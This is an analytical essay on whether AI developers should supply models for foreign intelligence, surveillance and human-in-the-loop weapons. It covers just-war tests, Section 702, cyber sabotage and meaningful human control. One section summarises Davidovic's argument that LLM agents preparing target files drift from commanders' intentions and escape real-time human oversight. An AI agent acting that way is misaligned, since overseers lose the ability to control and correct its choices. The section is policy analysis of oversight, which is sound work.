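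This is a strong argument for supplying intelligence agencies, but it rules out spying that serves a war of aggression or purely commercial gain. That condition is hard for a developer to meet, because a translated list of tank units looks the same whether the government means to repel an invasion or launch one, and the developer usually sees neither the translation nor the plan. On this view, a developer has to judge the customer at least as much as the task.

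David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, objected that an officer in the field could not apply such principles unaided. He wants written codes, recorded authorisation and parliamentary oversight. Fabre agrees that states ought to have these where they can, but denies that spying is unjustified without them. In November 1939 the German scientist Hans Ferdinand Mayer gave the British embassy in Oslo details of Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, and he seems to have been right to do it. Omand's point still matters more for a company than for a lone informant. A developer can't assess each operation, but it can ask whether a named official has to authorise one and whether anybody outside the agency checks.

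### Tests borrowed from the ethics of war

Several writers have adapted just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when and how a state may fight. Bellaby, in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, lists just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, last resort, proportionality and discrimination. Omand and Mark Phythian, a professor of politics, developed a similar framework in *Principled Spying* (2018). Four of the tests do most of the work:

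- Cause: the threat is serious enough to justify intruding on people.
- Necessity: no less harmful method would get the information.
- Proportionality: the expected benefit outweighs the harm, including harm to bystanders.
- Discrimination: the agency separates legitimate targets from everyone else.

The analogy between intelligence work and war is imperfect. Bellaby acknowledges the objection that much intelligence work is closer to policing than to war, because it consists of extensive and systematic data collection. The requirement of last resort fits worst, because a state that tried everything else before reading a hostile army's messages would learn of an attack only when it began. Seumas Miller draws this contrast with war in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021), and Henschke, in *Intelligence operations*, replaces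 last resort with "logical resort". Fabre avoids the difficulty by treating necessity and proportionality as rules for imposing any harm, in war or outside it.

### Consent and deception

Tony Pfaff, a US Army officer, and Jeffrey Tiel offered a different defence, which *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* sets out and criticises. They argue that members of intelligence agencies, and perhaps heads of state and soldiers, have joined a "game" and so accept that others will try to deceive, recruit or blackmail them, much as a football player accepts being tackled. The objection is that this consent is hypothetical, and hypothetical consent often doesn't justify what actual consent would. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers few people. It might justify reading a foreign general's messages, but not those of the general's daughter, who hasn't joined the game.

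The oldest objection to spying is that it depends on deceit. Immanuel Kant called spying an "infernal art". Fabre accepts that deception is presumptively wrong, but argues that guerrilla fighters planning an unjust attack have forfeited their right not to be deceived. It is harder to justify an agent moving into a commander's household, because the agent deceives the family too. Fabre's book allowed deceiving the family only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. Lars Christie objected that the relatives could expose the agent, so the agent may deceive them on purpose. Fabre conceded this case, but maintained that intentional deception is generally harder to justify than deception an agent merely foresees.

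Protecting a secret can also lead to deaths. During the Second World War the British let German submarines sink some Allied ships, because saving them would have revealed that Britain had broken the Enigma code. They also gave Germany false reports that made its rockets fall short of central London, which spared people there but killed others in the south of the city. Fabre finds the rocket deception harder to justify, because the Allies contributed to those deaths rather than merely allowing them. Christie finds the sinkings harder to justify, because letting the ships sink made use of the sailors.

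These arguments apply very differently to a language model's different intelligence tasks. Translating an intercepted message is secretive but deceives nobody. Posing as a friend online is intentional deception, and a model could do it to 10,000 people at once, most of whom threaten no one. A developer could therefore permit analysis and refuse to run false personas without contradicting itself.

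### What automation changes

Until recently, expense prevented much of the surveillance that the necessity test would rule out. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching someone for a month took a team, so the police kept it for important cases.

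**Example (invented): the price of reading one more person**

If an agency values advance warning of an attack at $10 million and pays linguists $500 to read a month of one person's messages, reading them is worth the money only when the chance that they reveal the attack is at least 1 in 20,000. If a model can do the same job for five cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 200 million, and the agency has a reason to read almost everybody's messages.

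If the agency counts the intrusion itself as a harm worth $100 per person, the threshold returns to about 1 in 100,000. But the agency does not have to pay for that harm, so it will include the harm in its calculation only if a rule requires it.

The $100 is arbitrary, and many people would object to pricing privacy at all. Something other than a price could substitute for cost, such as a cap on the number of targets, a written reason for each one, an outside judge's approval, or automatic deletion of whatever the analysts do not use.

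Automation arguably makes surveillance less objectionable. In the last chapter of her book, Fabre argues that only a human observer can violate someone's privacy. On her view, if software scans a million messages and people read fifty, most of the senders have suffered no such violation. Her main objection to mass surveillance is that biased technology concentrates scrutiny on already disadvantaged groups, a fault that better technology could in principle remove.

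That argument suits a keyword filter better than a language model. A filter discards messages that do not match, whereas a model can write a readable summary of every sender's life that an official could read next year, so the danger lies in what the agency is able to do. Fabre notes in the 2024 reply that an agency with bulk data has the material to watch a whole population, and that AI may be supplying the analytical capacity it used to lack. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), holding that bulk interception interferes with privacy from the early stages and that the interference grows as the agency gets closer to examining a person's messages.

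### The tests applied to two cases

**Example (invented): warning of troop movements**

A small country borders a larger one that has invaded before. The small country's intelligence agency taps the phones of 300 of its neighbour's supply officers, and linguists working with an AI model report that fuel convoys are moving towards the border.

The cause is serious, and interception is probably necessary because satellites can show the trucks but not the orders. The agency chose the officers for their role, which satisfies the discrimination requirement. It also holds messages from their relatives, and should delete those it does not need. The operation passes, but it would fail if the small country were planning its own unprovoked attack and wanted to know when the border was weakly defended, even though the model would do the same work.

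**Example (invented): profiling a foreign city**

An agency wants to find 200 insurgents among the two million residents of a foreign city. It buys location data, intercepts messages, and has a model write a file on each resident's work, friends, religion and debts, with a score for how likely they are to support the insurgency.

Suppose a model screens 2 million people, 200 of whom are insurgents, and flags 99% of the insurgents and 1% of everyone else. It flags 198 insurgents and 19,998 other people, so about 99% of those on the list are innocent. The harm is modest if a flag only leads an analyst to look again, but enormous if it leads to a raid or a strike. Files on people's debts and affairs would also be useful for blackmail.

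The cause may be as good as in the first case, but the project fails the discrimination requirement by design. It probably fails necessity too, since the agency could start with known insurgents and work outwards through their contacts. A much narrower project might pass, such as counting how many people sleep in each building, without recording names, to avoid killing them. The book argues that even a state fighting an unjust war has a "second-best" duty to spy to tell civilian sites from military ones.

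The developers' limits on domestic surveillance do not clearly stop the city project, because these residents are foreigners.

### The line between foreigners and citizens

The best argument for a stricter rule at home is that a government has more power over its own people. It can arrest, tax and prosecute them, which it usually can't do to people living under another government. It can also use surveillance to stay in office. A ruling party that reads the opposition's messages and identifies reporters' sources weakens the institutions that would otherwise expose and remove it. Spying on a foreign ministry does not damage those institutions in the same way.

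One objection to distinguishing between citizens and foreigners is that everyone has a right to privacy, whatever their citizenship. In a review for the CIA's journal, Gartin (2023) quotes the book's principle that a state owes protection "to all human beings wherever they reside in the world". The argument that a state has less power over foreigners than over its own citizens also has gaps. Foreigners cannot vote out the government that watches them. An occupying army governs foreigners, an air force can kill them, and immigration officials can turn them away at the border. US law also let agencies search intercepted data to vet foreign travellers.

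The power argument therefore supports giving citizens extra protection, but not leaving foreigners with none. The developers' terms come close to leaving foreigners unprotected when they ban only domestic mass surveillance.

Courts and governments disagree about how far the legal right to privacy reaches:

| Text or ruling | What it means for people abroad |
|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Article 17 protects everyone from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Article 2 obliges a state towards people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US reads this as requiring both; the UN Human Rights Committee does not. |
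| *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (US Supreme Court, 1990) | The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from US agents. |
| Ruling on the German foreign intelligence service (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020) | German constitutional rights bind the service when it intercepts foreigners abroad, though the protection may differ from that at home. |
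| *Big Brother Watch* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) | A state may intercept in bulk if it has safeguards from start to finish, including independent authorisation. Britain's earlier system fell short. |
| *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) | People living outside Britain can rely on the European Convention when British agencies intercept and search their messages in Britain. |
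| Executive Order 14086 (US president, 2022) | US signals intelligence must be necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. |

European courts give some protection to foreigners but still permit bulk collection. American constitutional law gives foreigners abroad very little protection, and a president can revoke the 2022 order.

Fabre and the international lawyer Steven Ratner disagree on a question close to whether a developer should simply adopt the law as its standard. Ratner derives the ethics of spying largely from what states do and have agreed to, including a liberty to spy on each other. Fabre objects that if international law came to permit mass surveillance of civilians a century from now, Ratner's approach would leave people no clear ground to condemn it. An "any lawful use" clause would likewise leave a developer no clear ground to object.

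### Incidental collection and Section 702

Even a government that accepts a line between spying on foreigners and spying on its own citizens has trouble keeping to it, because foreigners write to citizens. The main American example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from US companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. A special court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then order companies to help it target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

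The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 the year before. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the government credits the collection with informing more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That figure doesn't show how often analysts could have managed without the data.

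Officials can search the collected data for Americans' messages without a warrant. The FBI cut these searches from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, but the number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the FBI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Incidental collection can also help the Americans whose communications it picks up. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to agencies that asked for them, nearly double the 2024 number. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts against critical infrastructure.

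If a model's summary of a foreigner's messages mentions an American, such as a cousin in Ohio, no official has searched for that person. So a warrant rule for searches would not obviously apply, and the official count of searches would not necessarily rise.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but existing certifications stay valid until they expire. The court approved the latest on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies could hardly prepare 350,000 such applications a year. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence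 and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

Supporters of FISA Section 702 hope to renew it before the new Congress sits in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. The matter was still open in mid-November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy group anoni.net, adds that a warrant rule would protect only Americans, so agencies could go on searching foreigners' messages as before.

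### Other ways around the line

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of the intelligence that US agencies collect abroad without compelling American companies to help. The surveillance court does not approve these programmes. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved, and congressional committees oversee the programmes. An agency that taps a cable overseas will also pick up Americans' messages, and the public has no figures like those for Section 702 to judge how many.

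Intelligence agencies can also buy data instead of intercepting it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The NSA acknowledged in a letter released in January 2024 that it buys records of internet traffic, including some traffic wholly within the United States. More than 25 civil liberties groups asked Congress in November 2026 to stop agencies from using purchases to avoid warrant requirements. Commercial data also mixes nationalities. A file of phones seen in Istanbul includes those of American tourists, who may not be identifiable as American until an analyst or a model works out where each phone spends most nights.

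Allies can get around limits on domestic spying by sharing intelligence. Americans are foreigners to GCHQ, and Britons are foreigners to the NSA, so each agency may lawfully collect what the other could not easily collect at home. Executive Order 12333 forbids US agencies to ask others to do what it bars the agencies from doing themselves, but a partner may send material unprompted. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's rules for receiving such intelligence but faulted its rules for interception. Sharing also raises a moral question when the ally used bad methods. Fabre tentatively favours letting a government act on a warning of invasion that an ally's service obtained by sexual blackmail, provided that other sources corroborate it.

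A developer that permits foreign intelligence but refuses domestic surveillance will therefore still supply some domestic surveillance. OpenAI's amended terms partly address this by barring deliberate tracking of Americans, even with bought data. For incidental collection, a workable contract would have to specify whether the model masks a citizen's name, leaves the person out of summaries, or flags the record for a lawyer.

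### Where reading becomes hacking and sabotage

A model that can read a foreign ministry's emails may also be able to help steal them. The work runs through five steps:

1. Read material that the agency already holds.
2. Find a flaw in a foreign network.
3. Break in and copy files.
4. Leave hidden software behind to keep access.
5. Use that access to alter data, cut power or destroy equipment.

Fabre defends computer hacking to gather secrets, under the same conditions as other spying, so her theory can justify the first four steps. The fifth step is no longer espionage, because it aims to cause an effect rather than to learn something. US law also distinguishes the two by purpose. A president must formally approve covert action, meaning secret attempts to influence events abroad, but the definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Since 2018, Congress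 has treated secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts most of them from the covert action rules.

International lawyers focus more on an operation's results. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, though the methods used may do so. It reserves the term "attack" for operations that could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or damage objects.

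Software hidden in a power company's network can copy emails for years and then open the circuit breakers. A company that discovers it can't tell whether the intruder intended espionage or sabotage. In February 2024, US agencies judged that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was doing more than spying in American infrastructure, partly because the networks it chose had little intelligence value. A developer faces the same uncertainty about its own customer. If it lets an agency use a model to gain and keep access to a foreign power grid, it has already helped with most of the work of sabotaging that grid, whatever the contract calls the operation.

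## Moral and legal arguments on weapons with a human in the loop

Developers that let armed forces use their models in weapons usually rely on one safeguard, a person who approves each attack. Supporters think this keeps the military benefits of AI while a person still judges each killing and answers for it. Whether they are right depends on what that person knows and can still change when approving the attack.

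### The case for supplying them

The argument from national defence starts from the view, shared by nearly everyone except pacifists, that a country may use force against an invader. If Ukrainians may fire at tanks that cross their border, an engineer who helps them hit those tanks does not seem to wrong anyone. Amodei relied on this argument when he supported partially autonomous weapons. But it covers only justified wars, so here too the developer has to judge the customer as well as the task.

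In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument from precision, that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, it does not act out of panic or revenge, and it can combine data from many sensors before it fires. Arkin cited a US Army survey from 2006 in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians.

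This argument is awkward for keeping a human in the loop, because if fear and anger cause the crimes, a person who has to approve the shot can bring them back in. Supporters of human approval need to argue instead that people and software make different mistakes and can catch some of each other's. Software might identify a vehicle as an ambulance, while an officer might know about a wedding in the village that day.

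Greater precision also doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths. If better targeting cuts them from two per strike to one, but makes strikes so easy that an air force carries out 300 instead of 100, the total rises from 200 to 300.

The remaining argument is that an officer who must approve an attack can be responsible for it in a way that a machine can't, at least not in any sense that would satisfy a victim's family. The officer can refuse, ask for more evidence, and face a court martial for the decision afterwards.

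### The case against supplying any weapon

Someone who supplies the means for a wrongful killing may share in the wrong, even if someone else pulls the trigger. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), judge such contributors partly by how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Strict pacifists believe all killing in war is wrong, so they conclude that no developer should help with it. Most critics need only the weaker premise that some of the customer's attacks will be unjust and the developer can't tell which.

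Courts have punished suppliers who knew what their goods were for. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It acquitted a technician at the firm who had no influence over the sales. The case shows that knowledge and influence matter when a court judges a supplier, though selling software to an army is not comparable to that crime.

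A developer whose model runs on a classified network may have little knowledge of how it is used and little control over it. That makes legal liability less likely, but it is a poor moral excuse, because the company chose to sell the model for use where it can't monitor it. Rifle makers don't see each shot either, but they know what a rifle is for, while a customer can switch a general model from planning fuel deliveries to ranking targets without a new sale.

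Refusing to supply an army can also lead to deaths. If a model would have identified a building on a target list as a school, a developer that withheld the model bears some responsibility if the school is attacked. Unless pacifism is correct, the complicity argument does not show that all supply is wrong, but it does show that a developer should ask about an army's internal checks, as it would with an intelligence agency.

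### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out in detail. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

| Duty | What it requires | What software can contribute | What calls for judgment |
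|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects | Recognises a tank, a radar or a uniform | Whether a person is surrendering, wounded or a civilian |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Estimates the blast area and the number of people in it | How much civilian harm the advantage can justify |
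| Precaution | Check the target, choose the least harmful feasible method, and cancel if the facts change | Supplies fresh images and compares weapons and timings | When the checks are good enough, and how long it is safe to wait |

**Example (invented): an ammunition truck beside a block of flats**

An army finds an enemy truck full of shells parked beside a block of flats. The truck is a lawful target. Software estimates that a strike at noon would kill two civilians, while a strike at 3 a.m., when the residents are at home, would kill nine. If the army waits for the truck to drive on, it will probably kill no civilians, but the shells may reach a gun that is firing on a town.

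Software can produce all of these estimates, but the commander still has to decide whether the town can wait and, if it can't, whether two deaths would be excessive compared with silencing the gun. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, and conscientious officers could disagree.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues that all three duties "presuppose context-specific human judgement". According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. The protocol partly supports this reading. Its rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 1977 only people could do this, but the text doesn't explicitly require that they be people.

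The ICRC's claim is about who has the authority to decide, so better software would not refute it. It is easily confused with the claim that software cannot make such judgments, which depends on the state of the technology. Language models already handle context far better than older targeting software did.

Individual approval also makes the legal task much smaller. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", such as a shape or a heat signature, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that a commander must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander who approves a single strike has to assess only that strike, with up-to-date information. This matters most when a target's status can change quickly, as when a soldier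 surrenders.

### The responsibility gap and the dignity objection

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that people normally blame an operator for what a machine does only if the operator could predict and control it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so it may be unfair to blame either.

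Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system could make mistakes, and they could not have foreseen this one. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such a weapon is unethical.

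One reply is that an officer who launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, much as an owner is responsible for letting a dangerous dog loose. This only partly closes the responsibility gap, because the officer may be guilty of recklessness but nobody decided to kill prisoners.

The dignity objection would apply even if a court could always find someone to blame. Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a decision to take a life is legitimate only if a human, who can grasp what a life is worth, has considered it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reached a similar view in a 2013 report, writing that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people.

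Critics of the dignity objection reply that artillery shells and bombs already kill people nobody has thought about. A villager might also rather have her house spared by an autonomous weapon than hit by one that a person aimed after careful thought. The objection is therefore weakest if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians.

Human approval seems to answer both objections, but only if the officer who approves the attack has a real chance to reject it. The officer can then be blamed for the attack, and a person has considered the death before it happens.

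### What makes approval meaningful

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers of technology, proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

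Neither condition mentions approving each attack.

**Example (invented): two ways to approve a strike**

Suppose an officer has ten minutes to review 40 proposed targets, or 15 seconds for each. The screen shows a photograph, a location and a score. She doesn't know how the software calculates the score or how often it is wrong, and the software doesn't check whether a target is a medic. She approves all 40. The arrangement fails tracking, because the system doesn't take into account a fact that would make an attack unlawful. It probably fails tracing too, unless someone else involved understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for them.

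In another headquarters, an officer considers one target for 20 minutes. He can open the original video and messages, he knows that the software often confuses farm vehicles with missile launchers, and he can postpone the strike without having to justify the delay. His approval has a good chance of meeting both conditions.

Both officers are in the loop, so a contract that requires only human approval would treat them alike.

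The first officer may also be blamed for a system she could not have corrected. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its builders. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the control room staff. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it.

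Elish's point implies that human approval hides the responsibility gap, rather than closing it, if the officer who gives it lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. The army has someone to punish, but the punishment is unfair. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, makes the problem worse.

### AI agents that act before the approval

Language models may also weaken approval by shaping everything the approving officer sees. Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, makes this argument about agents based on large language models in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* ("kill chain" is another name for the targeting cycle). Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radars, intercepted messages and patrols into a single picture.

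Older fusion software follows rules that people wrote or trained into it in advance. An agent can take a plain instruction, such as to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and work out the steps for itself. Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work and also move decisions away from people:

- Initiative. The agent decides when it has enough evidence, when to send another drone and when to ask a person.
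- Interpretation. It decides what conflicting reports mean, for instance when a drone shows four vehicles and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number.
- Goal-directedness. It breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it may lose part of what the commander intended.
- Dynamic memory. It uses past cases to read new ones. If tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a less certain match next time.

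Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must help explain why a particular target was hit. She argues that if an AI agent selected and interpreted the evidence, the explanation lies mostly in what the agent did, even though an officer approved the strike.

One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people have already exercised judgment by designing and testing the agent. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but replies that an agent that rewrites its plans and learns from experience can end up too far from anything its designers or commander intended.

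Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously, and accepts that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But she thinks the agent would process too much too quickly for a person to follow, so a second AI system would have to monitor it. The person would then judge whether the monitor works properly rather than whether the target is right.

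The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who receives a file from a police officer. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a remedy. Prosecutors can ask what else the police have, and legal systems can punish police who hide evidence. Similarly, an approving officer could have access to the raw material, see a list of what the agent discarded, and have staff check a random sample. Commanders have always depended on subordinates to filter information, but a human subordinate can be held responsible for an omission and an agent can't, so the checks on an agent need to be stricter.

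Davidovic's claim that real-time oversight is impossible is also a prediction, and she does not test it in the paper. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but she acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language model at its centre. Her argument is strongest for an agent that chooses its own sources and builds the whole picture of a situation, and much weaker for a model that translates a message for an analyst to read.

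Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She recommends better testing, fixed rules that don't depend on the language model's interpretation, and a limit on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She also warns against treating a final human sign-off as the main safeguard, which is the role it would have under most developers' terms. If a developer followed her argument, its contract would cover the preparation of the target file as well as the approval.

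### Missile defence

Defence against missiles is the hardest case for a rule that a person must approve every attack.

**Example (invented): eight missiles and fifteen seconds**

A ship's radar detects a missile 21 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 700 metres per second. The missile will hit the ship in 30 seconds. The radar needs five seconds to confirm the detection, and the ship has to fire at least ten seconds before impact, so the crew has 15 seconds to approve the shot.

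That is enough time to approve a shot at one missile, but if eight arrive together and each approval takes five seconds, the crew can approve shots at only three before time runs out.

The ICRC notes that militaries have for years used close-in defences, such as those on warships, that fire automatically while a person watches. Most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator can nearly always intervene. The important human decision comes earlier, when an officer switches on automatic fire and sets the area, the type of target and the duration.

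This arrangement can satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions even though nobody approves each shot. The system responds to the relevant facts, mainly whether something is flying at the ship fast enough to be a missile, and the officer who switched it on can understand it and answer for it. The dignity objection hardly applies, because the system targets missiles rather than people.

Weapons with a human in the loop can still kill people by mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

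A limit based on the type of target would let a developer accept this work without also accepting a supervised drone that hunts people, as it would if it permitted any supervised weapon. If it instead required approval for every shot, it would have to refuse the work, and a crew might die as a result. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon activated while the bus was carrying soldiers could hit it later, when it was full of civilians, which is much less likely to happen with a tank.

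The ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. A developer could write these limits into a contract without waiting for a treaty.

### Wrong in principle, or not yet reliable

Opponents of fully autonomous weapons often seem to agree but have different reasons, as a court brief supporting Anthropic shows. Fourteen scholars filed it in March 2026 as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They argue that fully autonomous weapons can never meet the conditions of a just war, because judging proportionality and sparing civilians takes practical wisdom, which they describe as "not mere pattern matching". They conclude that a human has to do both in each case.

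The scholars point out that Anthropic objects for a different reason, the current limits of the technology. They agree that today's models are unfit for the task, and contrast the Pentagon's demands with the standard of "demonstrably safe AI" that Waymo, a self-driving car company, sets for itself.

**Example (invented): when the model becomes more accurate than the officer**

Suppose that thorough tests in 2029 show that a model misidentifies one target in 1,000, while trained officers misidentify one in 100. These results would answer the objection that the model is unreliable. Reliability might even become an argument for removing the officer, if officers who overrule the model are usually wrong. The results would not weaken the theologians' objection.

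Amodei also gave the lack of proper oversight as a reason, so Anthropic might still refuse even if accuracy improved. Reliability also requires more than average accuracy. A model might do well in tests but fail when an enemy tries to fool it, or repeat the same mistake across a thousand drones. Engineers may still solve these practical problems. A developer that refuses because models are unreliable should state in advance which tests would change its answer. Otherwise, a large contract or a war may lead it to agree before the models have been shown to be reliable.

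Refusing autonomous weapons on principle is a more durable position. But its supporters should admit that if these weapons killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting additional deaths to keep a person in charge.

Doubts about reliability also apply to the use that developers permit, in which a human stays in the loop. A model that is too error-prone to choose targets alone will make the same errors when it proposes targets to an officer. Only the officer's checking makes this use safer, so the case for permitting it depends on how many of the model's errors officers catch.

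### The UN and REAIM talks at the end of 2026

International rules could relieve developers of some of these decisions, but governments have not agreed on any. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

After three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report in early September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. It also dropped the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which come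 closest to what tracking and tracing would require in practice.

Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. In a transcript of a follow-up meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should choose its own form of human control and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to human control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

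At the treaty's review conference in November, which was supposed to decide the next steps, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without any commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

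Even a successful treaty might not cover most of what frontier developers sell, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, not weapons with a human in the loop or software that proposes targets.

A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. Davidovic notes that a commission linked to the summits warned in 2025 that human judgment about the use of force could erode. The third summit took place in Spain in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The declaration is not legally binding.

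## Strategic arguments for and against supplying both uses

The moral arguments depend mostly on the customer's cause and on what the approving officer can know and change. The strategic arguments also depend on how other governments react. A tool that makes one country safer may lead a rival to negotiate, arm or strike first.

### Arming democracies to deter rivals

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Amodei makes the most developed argument that AI companies should contribute to it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state that alone controlled such a system could outthink every rival army, design better drones and perhaps break into any computer. Amodei thinks only comparable AI could defend against it, so he wants democracies to have such AI first and to "match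 and outclass" autocracies militarily. He gives this as Anthropic's reason for supplying intelligence and defence agencies.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share drones and AI-driven intelligence and deny advanced chips to its adversaries.

The Pentagon also sees a race, but accepts more risk to win it. In the January 2026 Department of War memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. One project in the memorandum would develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

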